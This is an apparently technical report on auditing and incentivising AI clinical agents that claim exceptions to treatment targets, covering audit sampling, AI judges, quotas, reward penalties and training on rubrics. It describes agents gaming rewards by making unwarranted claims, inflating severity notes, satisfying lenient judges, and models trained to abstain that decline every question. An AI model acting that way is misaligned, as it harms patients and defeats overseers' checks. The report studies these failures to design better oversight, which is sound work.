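An audit of claims cannot detect under-claiming, because the missed exceptions are among the decisions in which the agent claimed nothing. There are many more of these decisions, and few of them contain an error. If the agent misses a warranted exception in 1% of them, a review of 300 will find about three. At five minutes a case, each reviewer would need 25 hours, and the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from 0.3% to 2.9%. About one such sample in 20 would contain no missed exceptions, so finding none would not rule out a miss rate of nearly 1%.

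Reviewing a larger share of complex patients will find more errors. Suppose complex patients make up a tenth of the decisions without a claim, and the agent misses an exception in 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, or 1% overall. With 150 reviews from each group, clinicians would find about nine missed exceptions, compared with three in 300 random reviews. That gives the developer more examples to learn from but hardly improves the estimate of the overall rate. Even with correct weighting, the standard error falls only from 0.57 to 0.55 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the simple patients, who make up 90% of these decisions. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing such high-risk samples separately from random ones.

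For an agent with a low exception rate, the operator should make the same checks in the same order, then begin the audit with these decisions. Lost claims and outdated frailty flags can make a good agent look as if it is missing exceptions.

### Using an AI judge to review more cases

Clinicians can read a few hundred charts, but a widely used agent may make thousands of decisions a day. Operators may want a second AI to review the rest. Abou Mrad and colleagues call such a system an *AI judge*, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria. A judge could read every decision and flag exceptions that seem unwarranted, as well as cases where an exception seems to be missing.

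Judges seem to be worst at noticing omissions. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges of eight designs did little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. They were much better at spotting added or altered facts. If exception claims follow the same pattern, under-claiming would remain harder for a judge to catch than an invented reason.

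Overall agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five others still agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes. Similarly, if an agent missed an exception in 1% of the decisions where it claimed none, a judge that approves all of those decisions will agree with clinicians 99% of the time without catching any of the missed exceptions.

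They therefore propose checking the judge continually. Clinicians who do not know its verdicts would review random samples of the cases it flagged and the cases it passed. When a clinician's disagreement with the judge leads to further review, other reviewers would also check a sample of cases on which the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The operator would then use a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart or a sequential probability ratio test to track how often clinicians and the judge disagree.

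The same kind of chart could track disagreements instead of exception claims, with a higher expected probability for borderline patients, but only audited cases would count. If disagreements were about as common as agent A's expected claims, a chart with a limit of 4.5 would need about 350 audits, or four months at 20 a week, to detect a doubling of the odds of disagreement. It would also be sensible to chart the errors the judge misses separately from its false alarms, because a fall in one could hide a rise in the other.

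More disagreement could mean that the judge, the agent or the patients have changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest checking the judge as one would an agent, by rerunning it on a fixed set of cases and having clinicians review new ones. When the chart signals a change, they suggest examining the clinical system, the judge, its criteria and the case mix, as thoroughly as the risk warrants.

The paper describes its specific requirements as proposals that still need testing, and it presents no data from a chart of this kind. It cites as precedents the surgical CUSUM and the retrospective tests on the Bristol and Shipman data, which tracked patients' deaths. It does not discuss exception claims. The paper says teams should report the size of their audits, the threshold for action and how quickly they could detect a change, but it recommends no values for these.

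It also does not explain how to estimate the expected rate of disagreement, which could take many audits. If clinicians and the judge disagreed on 3.3% of cases, finding 50 disagreements would take about 1,500 audits, as many as the expert panel needed to set the reference for agent A.

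## What a quota on exceptions can and cannot guarantee

Reading charts takes clinicians a lot of time, so an operator may look for a rule that leaves agents nothing to gain from unwarranted claims, even if nobody reviews them. One candidate is a *quota*, which fixes or caps the number of exceptions an agent may claim over a set of cases. A university grading curve is a quota on high marks, and the instructor has to decide which students deserve them most.

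Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, a quota leads people to report honestly what only they know. The proofs assume that people always choose the report that benefits them most. None of the work described here tested a quota on an AI system or on exception claims.

### How a quota can make honesty pay

Suppose an agent gains 1 point from each warranted claim and 0.4 points from each unwarranted one. With no quota, it claims an exception for all 200 of its patients. But if 20 patients warrant an exception and the operator allows exactly 20 claims, an unwarranted claim gains 0.4 points and uses up a claim that could have gained 1. The agent then scores highest by claiming exceptions for the 20 patients who warrant them.

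*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that this reasoning applies very widely. In one of its examples, two people vote on a series of issues and care either mildly or strongly about each. When they disagree, the outcome should go to whoever cares more, but on a single issue both would say they care strongly. If each person must instead declare strong feelings on exactly half of the issues, anyone who exaggerates on one issue has to understate their feelings on another that matters more to them. An earlier study the paper cites is closer to exception claims. In it, Townsend (1982) found that two parties could share risk almost efficiently if there was a limit on how often the one with a varying income could claim to have had a bad period.

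In the general version, each agent reports what it has privately observed about every case, and each kind of report must appear as often as that kind of case is known to occur. The operator then makes every decision as if the reports were true. As the number of cases grows, the shares of false reports and wrong decisions approach zero.

The proof assumes that the cases are independent, so one patient's need for an exception does not help predict the next patient's. It also assumes that the operator knows how often each kind of case occurs, and that an agent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the separate cases. The decision rule must also be *efficient*, meaning no other rule would make one party better off on average without making another worse off.

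*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one step in the 2007 paper. Jackson and Sonnenschein defined an approximately truthful agent as one that tells as few lies as the quota allows, but their proof used a different definition, which permits more lies. The theorem holds with a looser limit on lies, and the share of lies still shrinks to zero.

### The right rate and the wrong patients

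An agent with a fixed number of exception claims uses them where it gains most. It therefore chooses the right patients only if it gains more from warranted claims than from unwarranted ones, and a reward for meeting targets can easily make the unwarranted claims more rewarding.

In this example, an agent manages 200 patients with high blood pressure under the toy reward from the first section, which gives 1 point for meeting the target, −1 for missing it and 0 for an exception. If a patient has probability *p* of meeting the target, the agent scores 1 − 2*p* points more on average by claiming an exception than by trying.

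| Patients | Number | Exception warranted? | Chance of meeting target | Gain from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail, faint when treated | 20 | Yes | 80% | −0.6 |
| Often miss their tablets | 30 | No | 20% | +0.6 |
| Others | 150 | No | 70% | −0.4 |

With a quota of 20, the agent claims all 20 exceptions for patients who miss their tablets. These patients need help taking their tablets rather than an exception, so all 20 claims are unwarranted. The 20 frail patients get treatment that makes them faint, which brings the total to 40 wrong decisions out of 200. Yet the agent's exception rate is 10%, as expected, and its O/E ratio is 1. Drawing 20 names at random would do slightly better, with 36 wrong decisions on average, because about two of the names would belong to frail patients. The quota prevents some harm, since without it the agent would claim exceptions for all 30 patients who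 miss their tablets and get 50 decisions wrong.

The condition that fails here is called *cyclical monotonicity*. Imagine that the agent takes a few patients and passes their decisions around in a circle, so that each patient gets the decision intended for the next. A decision rule is cyclically monotone if no exchange of this kind raises the agent's total payoff. When the only choices are to claim or not to claim, it is enough to check swaps between two patients. The rule "claim exactly when an exception is warranted" then passes if

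*g*(warranted) ≥ *g*(unwarranted)

for every such pair of patients, where *g* is the agent's gain from claiming. In the example, moving a claim from a frail patient to one who misses tablets raises the agent's payoff by 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2 points. A fixed bonus or penalty for every claim would not help, because it changes both gains equally. For the same reason, a quota can correct an agent that likes all claims too much, but not one that prefers the wrong claims.

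*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) proves that this condition is necessary. If it fails, no rule based on the agent's own reports can bring the share of wrong decisions close to zero, however many cases the rule covers and even if it adds payments or penalties. The agent can gain by swapping its reports between cases, and because the swap doesn't change how often it makes each kind of report, its expected payments stay the same.

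Information from other sources can overcome this limit. If staff had recorded which patients were frail, the operator could set one quota for frail patients and another for everyone else, which would block the swap in the example. Clinicians can also find facts in the charts that nobody coded.

Jackson and Sonnenschein did not need to assume cyclical monotonicity separately, because it follows from efficiency in their setting, where each party's payoff depends only on the decision and that party's own private information. But a clinical operator's payoff also depends on whether the patient needs the exception, and the agent may be the only one who has observed that. Economists call this *interdependent values*.

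Jackson and Sonnenschein claimed that honest reporting would still be an equilibrium with interdependent values, but Ball and Kattwinkel give a counterexample. Two people may get a public project that is worth −2, 1 or 3 to each. All nine combinations are equally likely, and only the first person knows both values. The efficient rule builds the project when the sum is positive, as it is in six combinations. The first person would rather build it whenever their own value is positive, which also happens in six. They can therefore misreport to get the project in the cases they prefer and still meet the quota, which leads to the wrong decision in two of the nine combinations.

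### How many errors to expect

Even an agent that prefers the right claims will make errors under a quota, because the number of warranted exceptions varies by chance. If 24 of 200 patients warrant an exception and the quota is 20, four of them go without. If only 16 do, the agent has to make four unwarranted claims to meet the quota. Ball and Kattwinkel calculate how large such errors can be for a finite number of cases. For any particular set of patients,

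share of wrong decisions ≤ (*m* − 1) × *d*

where *m* is the number of possible decisions and *d* is the smallest share of decisions that would have to change to fit the quota. (In the general theorem, *m* is the number of kinds of case. The version used here applies to a single agent and a rule that involves no randomness, so it does not matter that patients differ in thousands of ways.) For claim or no claim, *m* is 2 and the bound is exact. With 24 warranted exceptions and a quota of 20, *d* is 4/200, and 2% of decisions are wrong.

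The operator doesn't know in advance how many exceptions a set of patients will warrant. If the quota matches the true average and the *K* cases are independent, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(*m* − 1)^(3/2) / (2√*K*)

In Ball and Kattwinkel's example, a doctor prescribes one of three drugs to each of 200 patients under a quota. The formula gives 10%, so on average no more than 20 patients get the wrong drug. When the only choice is whether to claim an exception, the formula simplifies to 1/(2√*K*), which is 3.5% for 200 patients. The table compares this bound with the expected errors when each patient has a 10% chance of warranting an exception.

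| Patients | Average warranted exceptions | Upper bound on expected errors | Expected errors at a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 24 |

An error of 3.4 patients in 200 is under 2% of decisions, but it is large relative to the 20 patients who warrant an exception. On average, half of the errors are missed exceptions and half are unwarranted claims. If the variance in the number of warranted exceptions were four times what chance predicts, as with the overdispersed claim counts described earlier, the expected error would double to about seven patients.

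Setting a separate quota for each group of patients also loosens the bound, because each group is smaller. Dividing 200 patients into five groups of 40 would raise the bound from 3.5% to 7.9%.

#### The cascade of lies

The factor *m* − 1 appears because a small mismatch can lead an agent to misreport many cases. Suppose a doctor has four patients and a quota of one prescription at each of four doses. Two patients need the lowest dose, one needs the second and one needs the third. The doctor could meet the quota with one error by giving the highest dose to a patient who needs the lowest. But that might be dangerous, so the doctor may prefer to move three patients up one dose each. Three of the four prescriptions are then wrong, although the quota differed from the patients' needs by only one patient in four.

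Ball and Kattwinkel call such a chain of false reports a "cascade of lies". They treat the agent's choice as a problem of moving goods at the lowest cost, in which the agent has to rearrange the actual mix of cases into the mix the quota requires. Cyclical monotonicity means the agent never gains by moving reports in a circle, so a chain never has to return to a kind of case it has already passed through. With *m* kinds of case, the chain therefore has at most *m* − 1 steps.

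A cascade cannot happen with only two options, which is a reason to set one quota for all claims rather than a separate quota for each permitted reason. With three reasons and "no claim", *m* is 4, and the bound for 200 patients rises from 3.5% to 18% if a false reason counts as an error.

No other mechanism without transfers (payments or penalties) can improve on the general guarantee for a particular set of patients. Ball and Kattwinkel prove this by constructing, for any number of case types, a situation in which every such mechanism can do as badly as the guarantee allows. This is a worst-case result, so a different rule might still do better for a particular clinic.

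The guarantee also does not cover all of the agent's best strategies. Ball and Kattwinkel show that at least one meets the bound, but an agent that is indifferent between patients has many. Under the toy reward for anticoagulants, every claim lowers the agent's reward by exactly 1 point. If the agent has to make 20 claims, its reward is the same whichever 20 patients it picks. If the quota is only a cap, the agent makes no claims, just as it would without a quota. For a single agent, the bound applies to every best strategy if each exchange away from the right decisions strictly lowers the agent's payoff.

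### When the quota is set at the wrong level

A larger number of patients reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to a wrong quota. Ball and Kattwinkel find that when a doctor with many patients chooses among three drugs, and the quota underestimates the need for one drug by 1 percentage point, less than 2% of patients get the wrong drug. When the only choice is whether to claim an exception, a quota that is wrong by 1 percentage point makes 1% of decisions wrong.

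That guarantee is much weaker than it sounds when exceptions are rare. Agent A's original mix of 1,000 patients included 33 who warranted an exception. A quota 1 percentage point too low would allow 23 claims, so nearly a third of those 33 patients would not get one. An unrecorded change in the patients can be worse. In the earlier example, where 59 exceptions were warranted but the reference still predicted 33, a quota of 33 would wrongly deny 26 patients an exception, which is 2.6% of all decisions but 44% of the warranted exceptions.

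A single quota for all agents causes errors when their case mixes differ, though operators may choose it because it looks fair. Agents A and B had 1,000 patients each, with 33 and 98 expected exceptions, or 6.55% of their patients combined. If those expectations are right, a quota of 6.55% would make agent A claim about 32 unwarranted exceptions and stop agent B from claiming about 32 warranted ones. Basing each agent's quota on the expected count for its own patients avoids both problems, as long as the reference is accurate.

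An inaccurate reference does more harm in a quota than in a monitor. If the reference is too low, reviewers using a monitor waste time investigating a sound agent, whereas a binding quota at the same level changes patients' treatment before anyone has investigated.

If the operator imposed a fixed penalty for each claim, it would not need to know how often exceptions are warranted. The agent would claim exceptions in exactly the warranted cases if the penalty were more than its gain from an unwarranted claim but less than its gain from a warranted one. The operator would have to know those gains to set the penalty, and the agent would still have to gain more from warranted claims than from unwarranted ones.

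### When the operator does not know the agent's preferences

An operator can set a quota without knowing how strongly the agent wants to claim exceptions. Alex Frankel (2014) studied this advantage when someone delegates several decisions to an agent and both prefer higher actions in higher states (for example, larger doses for more severe illness). According to Ball and Kattwinkel, Frankel found that quota-like mechanisms give the best worst-case result when the agent's preferences are otherwise unknown. He assumed that the exact distribution of cases was known.

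Under such a mechanism, the agent in effect ranks its 200 patients by how strongly each warrants an exception, and the operator accepts the top 20. Two agents that rank the patients in the same order then get the same 20 exceptions accepted, even if one would claim 100 without the quota and the other five. But the agent in the blood pressure example would put the patients who miss their tablets at the top, so its ranking would be as wrong as its claims.

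Frankel's later work makes stronger assumptions about preferences. The best rule caps a weighted average of the agent's decisions if losses grow with the square of the error, the agent's bias is constant, and the states follow a normal distribution. This rule would suit numerical decisions, such as doses, better than yes-or-no claims.

An operator could test the agent's ranking on cases that a panel has already judged. Each test would pair a patient who warrants an exception with one who does not, and the agent could claim an exception for only one of them. An agent that chose the right patient in 95 of 100 pairs would be a reasonable candidate for a quota. One that chose correctly in only 50 would do no better than chance, and a score far below 50 would suggest that its reward favours the wrong patients. The pairs would have to include difficult cases, because an agent could correctly choose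 a patient with a brain bleed over one with a nosebleed and still rank frail patients badly.

### Patients who arrive one at a time

All these guarantees assume that the agent sees every patient before it chooses. In a clinic, it has to decide about each patient without knowing who will come next.

Suppose an agent with 200 patients a year has a cap of 20 claims, and each patient has a 10% chance of warranting an exception. Even if the agent makes only warranted claims, the cap is too low in about 44% of years. In roughly one year in ten, at least 26 patients warrant an exception, so six or more go without. The woman with the brain bleed might get an exception if she arrives in March, but be given the anticoagulant if she arrives in December, after the quota has run out. A quota that requires exactly 20 claims can also lead to unwarranted claims at the end of the year. In about one year in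 ten, no more than 14 patients warrant an exception, so the agent has to make at least six unwarranted claims to reach 20.

An agent that plans ahead might refuse a warranted exception in June to save the claim for a patient whose case warrants it more. Ball and Kattwinkel note that this can happen even if the agent's cases have so far matched the quota closely. An agent that values immediate rewards more than later ones may instead use up its claims early. They compare this with American cash assistance, which a family can collect for up to 60 months over a lifetime. To discourage early use, some states add a second limit, such as 24 months in any 60-month period.

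A rolling limit might allow an agent 20 claims in any 200 consecutive patients. This would remove the rush at the end of the year, but a faultless agent would reach the limit even more often, because every run of 200 patients would have to stay within it.

Ball and Kattwinkel propose a discounted quota, in which a claim made today uses more of the allowance than a later one. The weight of a claim falls over time at the same rate as the value the agent places on future rewards. For a single agent with independent cases and a known distribution, the share of wrong decisions approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient, if the right decisions are strictly better for the agent than any exchange. However, that share can fall arbitrarily slowly, so this design provides no bound like the 3.5% one for 200 patients.

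Patients who arrive close together may also have similar needs, for instance when a clinic takes over a nursing home. According to Ball and Kattwinkel, Guo and Hörner (2018) studied repeated decisions about whether to give someone a good when that person's need for it tends to persist, and found that a discounted quota was not the best rule.

A looser cap reduces the risk of running out of claims. With a limit of 30, a faultless agent would need more in only about one year in 100, but in an ordinary year an agent could make ten unwarranted claims without exceeding the limit. Ball and Kattwinkel also describe the work of Escobar and Toikka (2013), who use statistical tests to reject a history of reports that would be unlikely if the agents were truthful. This method resembles a control chart and also depends on accurate knowledge of how cases arise.

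A quota can also fail because the agent has no information about it. Many AI systems handle each patient in a separate session, so the agent cannot weigh one claim against another unless the operator tells it how many remain. If the operator does, two patients with identical charts may get different treatment for no medical reason, because one arrived after the claims had run out.

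## Using the rate signal in an agent's reward

A quota stops an agent at a fixed number of claims, even if the next patient has a brain bleed. An operator could instead let the agent exceed the expected count but penalize it for doing so in its training reward. The operator could penalize the gap between observed and expected claims, or penalize each claim by an amount that rises while the rate is too high. It could also use the rate only to decide how many claims clinicians audit, and base the reward on what they find. Or it could keep the rate out of training and use it to decide whether to release a new version of the agent.

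Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these designs on exception rates. The evidence comes from rate limits in other kinds of training, from language models trained to decline questions, and from medical models trained on checklists.

### A penalty on the gap

The simplest design subtracts *c*(*O* − *E*)² from the agent's total reward, where *c* sets how harsh the penalty is. One more claim raises *O* by 1, so it costs the agent

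*c*(*O* − *E* + 1)² − *c*(*O* − *E*)² = *c*[2(*O* − *E*) + 1]

Agent A made 60 claims against 33 expected. With *c* at 0.01, its next claim would increase the penalty by 0.01 × 55 = 0.55 points. If it were 10 claims below the expected count, the next claim would change the penalty by 0.01 × (−19) = −0.19 points, raising the agent's reward by 0.19. Neither figure depends on the patient, so an agent that is 10 claims short gets the same 0.19 points for excepting a healthy man who once had a nosebleed as for excepting the woman with the brain bleed.

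Whether the agent treats a patient can depend arbitrarily on how many exceptions it has already claimed. Under the toy reward for blood pressure, claiming an exception for a patient with probability *p* of meeting the target gains the agent 1 − 2*p* points. When the agent is 27 claims over the expected number, it claims only for patients whose chance is below 22.5%. When it is 10 under, it claims for anyone whose chance is below 59.5%. A patient with a 50% chance would be treated in the first case but not in the second.

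The penalty can also be too weak to change the agent's behavior. Under the toy reward for anticoagulants, every claim loses the agent 1 point. If the agent has made no claims and the reference expects 33, the first claim reduces the penalty by only 0.65 points, so the agent still makes none. Doubling *c* raises that reduction to 1.30 points. The agent then makes 8 claims before the next one would lower its reward, but it has no reason to make them for the patients who need them.

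A penalty-free zone reduces these effects. The control limits are a natural boundary for it because a faultless agent will usually stay inside them. Agent A's standard deviation is 5.5 claims, so limits of 2 standard deviations allow a gap of 11 claims in either direction. The operator then penalises only the part of the gap beyond 11.

| Gap between observed and expected | Cost of the next claim, no zone | Cost of the next claim, zone of 11 |
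|---|---|---|
| 27 over | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 5 over | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10 under | −0.19 | 0 |
| 15 under | −0.29 | −0.07 |

Inside the zone, the agent has no reason to make a claim just to reach the expected count. But it can make 11 unwarranted claims without penalty, a third of the expected count. If the operator doubles the limits to allow for overdispersion, agent A loses only 0.11 points for its next claim even when it is 27 claims over the expected count.

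The zone also depends on how many cases the operator counts together. In a training batch of 64 patients with agent A's mix, the expected number of claims is about 2, with a standard deviation of 1.4. An agent could make 4 claims in every batch, or none, without leaving the zone. Counting over 16 batches gives much tighter limits, but training changes the agent after each batch, so the count mixes claims from different versions.

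All of this assumes the expected count, *E*, is right. After the unrecorded rise in complex patients described earlier, an agent that judged every patient correctly would be 26 claims above *E*. Without a zone, training would deduct 0.53 points for its next warranted claim. An agent that writes its own severity notes could avoid the penalty by writing notes that raise *E*.

### A price that rises while the rate is too high

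Under the quadratic penalty, an agent stops claiming when the next claim costs more than it gains, and that can leave it well above the expected count. An operator who wants the rate to reach a set limit can instead charge a price for every claim and keep adjusting it. Mathematicians call such a price a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the operator updates the price λ by the rule

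new λ = max(0, λ + η(*O* − *L*))

where *L* is the highest acceptable number of claims and η sets the size of each adjustment. The price rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose *L* is 44 (the 33 expected claims plus the zone of 11), η is 0.01, and agent A makes 5 fewer claims for every 0.1 added to the penalty.

| Round | Price | Claims | Claims over the limit | New price |
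|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 52 | 8 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 48 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 46 | 2 | 0.30 |

The penalty settles at 0.32 and the agent settles at 44 claims. If η were 0.05, the penalty would jump to 0.80 after the first round and claims would fall to 20. The next update would return the penalty to 0 and claims to 60, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely.

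Researchers have used such penalty weights in several other fields. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses almost the same rule to limit numerical errors, with a small allowance and a cap on the weight. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which limits harmful output from a language model, the weight rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell afterwards, as intended. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on reconstructing disordered speech, sets a minimum for a measure rather than a maximum, so the weight rises when the measure is too low. An operator could set a minimum claim rate to discourage under-claiming, but this would reward the agent for every extra claim, including unwarranted ones.

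A fixed penalty can work well when it applies to errors. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a small model whose answer the system either accepts or passes to a larger model. A limit on the average error rate becomes a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. A penalty on exceptions has to apply to every claim, because nobody knows at the time which claims are wrong. Agent A loses 0.32 points for each exception it claims, whether or not it is warranted, so it gives up the claims that gain it least, which may be the warranted ones, as with a quota.

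A separate penalty on exception claims for each patient group is better than a single penalty for all claims. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) contrasts a limit on an average, which has a single multiplier, with limits on individual training examples, which have one multiplier each. An operator can't set a limit for each patient without knowing who warrants an exception, but it can set one for each group. If agent A's whole excess were among simple patients, only claims for simple patients would be penalized.

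### Rewards based on other agents' rates

Setting the expected count from other agents' claims would save the cost of a clinical panel. But if those agents are also in training, the expected count will change as their claim rates change.

Suppose ten agents see patients like agent A's and each begins with 33 claims, the correct number. Each claim earns an agent 0.1 points more than the patient's care justifies. In every round, the operator subtracts from each agent's reward 0.01 times the square of the gap between its count and the others' average in the previous round. An agent does best by making 5 claims more than that average, so each agent's count rises from 33 to 38, then 43, and reaches 83 after ten rounds. If the operator used a fixed reference of 33 instead, each agent would stop at 38. If the operator kept the moving average but each claim reduced an agent's reward by 0.1 points,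 each agent would make 5 fewer claims every round and none by the seventh.

Throughout the drift, every agent's count equals the current average, so comparing the agents with one another doesn't reveal the drift. A penalty for deviating from that average keeps the agents' counts close together but has no effect on whether the average rises or falls.

The closest published method, *TIAR* (2026), trains a model to decline questions and bases the reward for declining on the model's other attempts at the same question. Declining earns 1 point if all those attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Known correct answers determine which attempts succeed, so the standard can't drift in the same way. For exception claims, a panel's verdicts would have to replace those answers.

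### One number for many decisions

A training method has to determine which decisions to encourage and which to discourage. This *credit assignment* problem is especially hard with a batch rate, which does not show which claims are wrong.

Suppose 33 of agent A's 60 claims are warranted and 27 are not. If training makes every claim less likely by the same proportion until 33 remain, about 18 of those will be warranted and 15 unwarranted. The agent will also miss the other 15 warranted exceptions. Its O/E ratio improves from 1.82 to 1, but its wrong decisions increase from 27 to 30.

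In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model answers the same case several times. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every answer carries the same penalty for the batch's exception rate, subtracting the average removes the penalty. The operator therefore has to convert it into a penalty on individual exception claims.

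Even then, the size of the penalty can have no effect. Suppose a model answers a case eight times, claims an exception once, and would get the same reward each time without the penalty. The claim's reward after the adjustment is −√7 (about −2.65) whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.55, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty. This will happen often if claims are rare.

Rewarding individual steps can improve an agent's results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026), a language model questioned simulated patients, with a small penalty for each question, and then chose an action. When only the final action earned a reward, the model often learned to ask one question and then act. In the diagnostic task, extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved average results across three training runs. Only two of the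 held-out diagnostic cases were high-risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about the patients for whom a missed exception would matter most.

A reward can also judge each treatment decision directly. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) compared a model's choices with those oncologists had documented for 950 patients. They preferred this to rewarding guideline adherence because doctors often depart from guidelines. A second model scored the information gathered, the treatment and the reasoning, each from 0 to 5. This reward has no term for how often the agent departs from guidelines. The agent can earn full marks for a departure that the oncologist also made, but it also learns from any unwarranted departures in the records.

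### Models rewarded for declining to answer

Developers use the same scale as the toy reward (1 point for success, −1 for failure and 0 for opting out) to train language models to decline questions they would probably get wrong. The training problem is similar, although a model declines because of its own limits and an agent should claim an exception because of the patient's needs.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that deduct *w* points for a wrong answer. The best policy is then to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*), but the paper proves that training can instead push a model towards declining every question. One necessary condition is that answering every question would lose points on average.

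The 200 blood pressure patients from the quota example can meet that condition. With *w* at 2, an agent should treat a patient whenever the chance of reaching the target exceeds 67%, so it should claim exceptions only for the 30 who often miss their tablets. But the average chance across all 200 is 63.5%, so treating everyone scores an average of −0.095 points per patient. If the agent's decisions for different patients depend on shared settings, this average loss makes it less likely to treat anyone, including the 170 worth treating. Treating fewer patients weakens both the signal that could correct the agent and the usual safeguard that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.095 to 0, so the agent appears to be improving.

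The proof covers simplified models, not the usual language model architecture. But Che and colleagues also trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and within ten steps it stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model eventually recovered. In *KARL* (2026), fixed rewards on this scale often led models to decline every question early in training. All the answers in a group then earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal.

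Less extreme over-abstention also occurs. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested TruthRL, a training method that uses this scale, on three models and three sets of factual questions. About 16% of the questions the trained models declined were ones they had answered correctly before training. If exception claims behaved similarly, about one in six would be unwarranted.

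It is unclear how well a developer can control the claim rate through the reward. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for declining as a way to adjust how often a model declines. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL models with different rewards for declining, the share of questions the models answered barely changed. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, models trained under different penalties for errors each did best when tested under similar penalties, so the penalty did affect what they learned. Leading models without this training rarely declined, even when the penalty for an error was 100 points. An operator should therefore measure how any penalty for claiming an exception affects the claim rate, rather than assume its effect.

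Che et al. and Zhang et al. both recommend taking the decision to decline out of training. For exceptions, the agent could report the probability that one is warranted and be scored in training against a panel's verdict. Che et al. use the score 1 − (*Y* − *r*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *Y* is 1 or 0. If the panel accepts the exception, *Y* is 1, so a report of 0.8 scores 0.96 and a report of 0.3 scores 0.51. The agent scores best on average by reporting its honest estimate.

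The operator then chooses the probability above which a report becomes a claim, and can change it without retraining the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested training for accuracy alone and deciding afterwards which answers to withhold. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this one had an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on average. It did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, a modest advantage. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence less informative, and Zhang and colleagues had to refit a separate confidence estimator afterwards. An operator would likewise need to recheck the reported probabilities after each update.

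### Letting the rate decide how many claims to audit

The rate can also determine how many claims clinicians review, without setting the reward. The operator has them audit a few of an agent's claims while its rate is within the control limits, and more when it goes outside them. The reward depends on whether the clinicians accept each audited claim.

Suppose an agent gains 0.6 points from an unwarranted claim, reviewers audit 30% of claims, and the agent loses 2.5 points for each claim they reject. If reviewers reject 90% of the unwarranted claims they audit and 10% of the warranted ones, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.9 × 2.5 = 0.68 points for an unwarranted claim and 0.08 for a warranted one.

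| Design | Average cost of an unwarranted claim | Average cost of a warranted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty, agent A 27 claims over | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Quadratic penalty with a zone of 11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Price per claim, once settled | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Audit of 30% of claims | 0.68 | 0.08 |

If reviewers audit only 5% of claims while the rate looks normal, the same penalty takes away an average of only 0.11 points per unwarranted claim. The agent could then gain reward by making unwarranted claims while keeping its rate just inside the limits. The operator can prevent this by making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of an audit: 2.5 points when reviewers audit 30% of claims, and 15 when they audit 5%. The average penalty per unwarranted claim is then 0.68 points at either audit rate, so the agent gains nothing by keeping its rate within the limits. However, rare,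 large penalties make training less stable.

Reviewers also have to audit decisions where the agent claimed no exception. Otherwise the agent could avoid every fine by never claiming one, even when an exception applied.

Human audits are hard to fit into training because the agent makes so many decisions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training runs of 300 steps, with 64 cases per step and eight answers per case, or 153,600 answers per run. At five minutes each, auditing 5% of these answers would take 640 hours. A developer will be tempted to use an AI judge instead, and the agent may then learn to give answers the judge accepts even when they don't meet the patient's needs.

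### What medical models learned from AI judges

In two 2026 studies, researchers trained medical models using *rubrics*, checklists of what a good answer should contain. An AI judge decided which items each answer met, and the model earned a reward based on the total.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one medical model with a weak judge and another with a strong one. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger AI models check the rubric items that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

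The judges often accepted an answer that met only part of an item. For exceptions, an item might require the agent to document a past bleed and explain why it outweighs the risk of a stroke. If a judge accepted the bleed alone, the agent would learn to mention bleeds without giving the explanation.

Training with a better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. The three stronger models preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric that gives points for naming contraindications could similarly reward an agent for listing ones that don't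 justify an exception.

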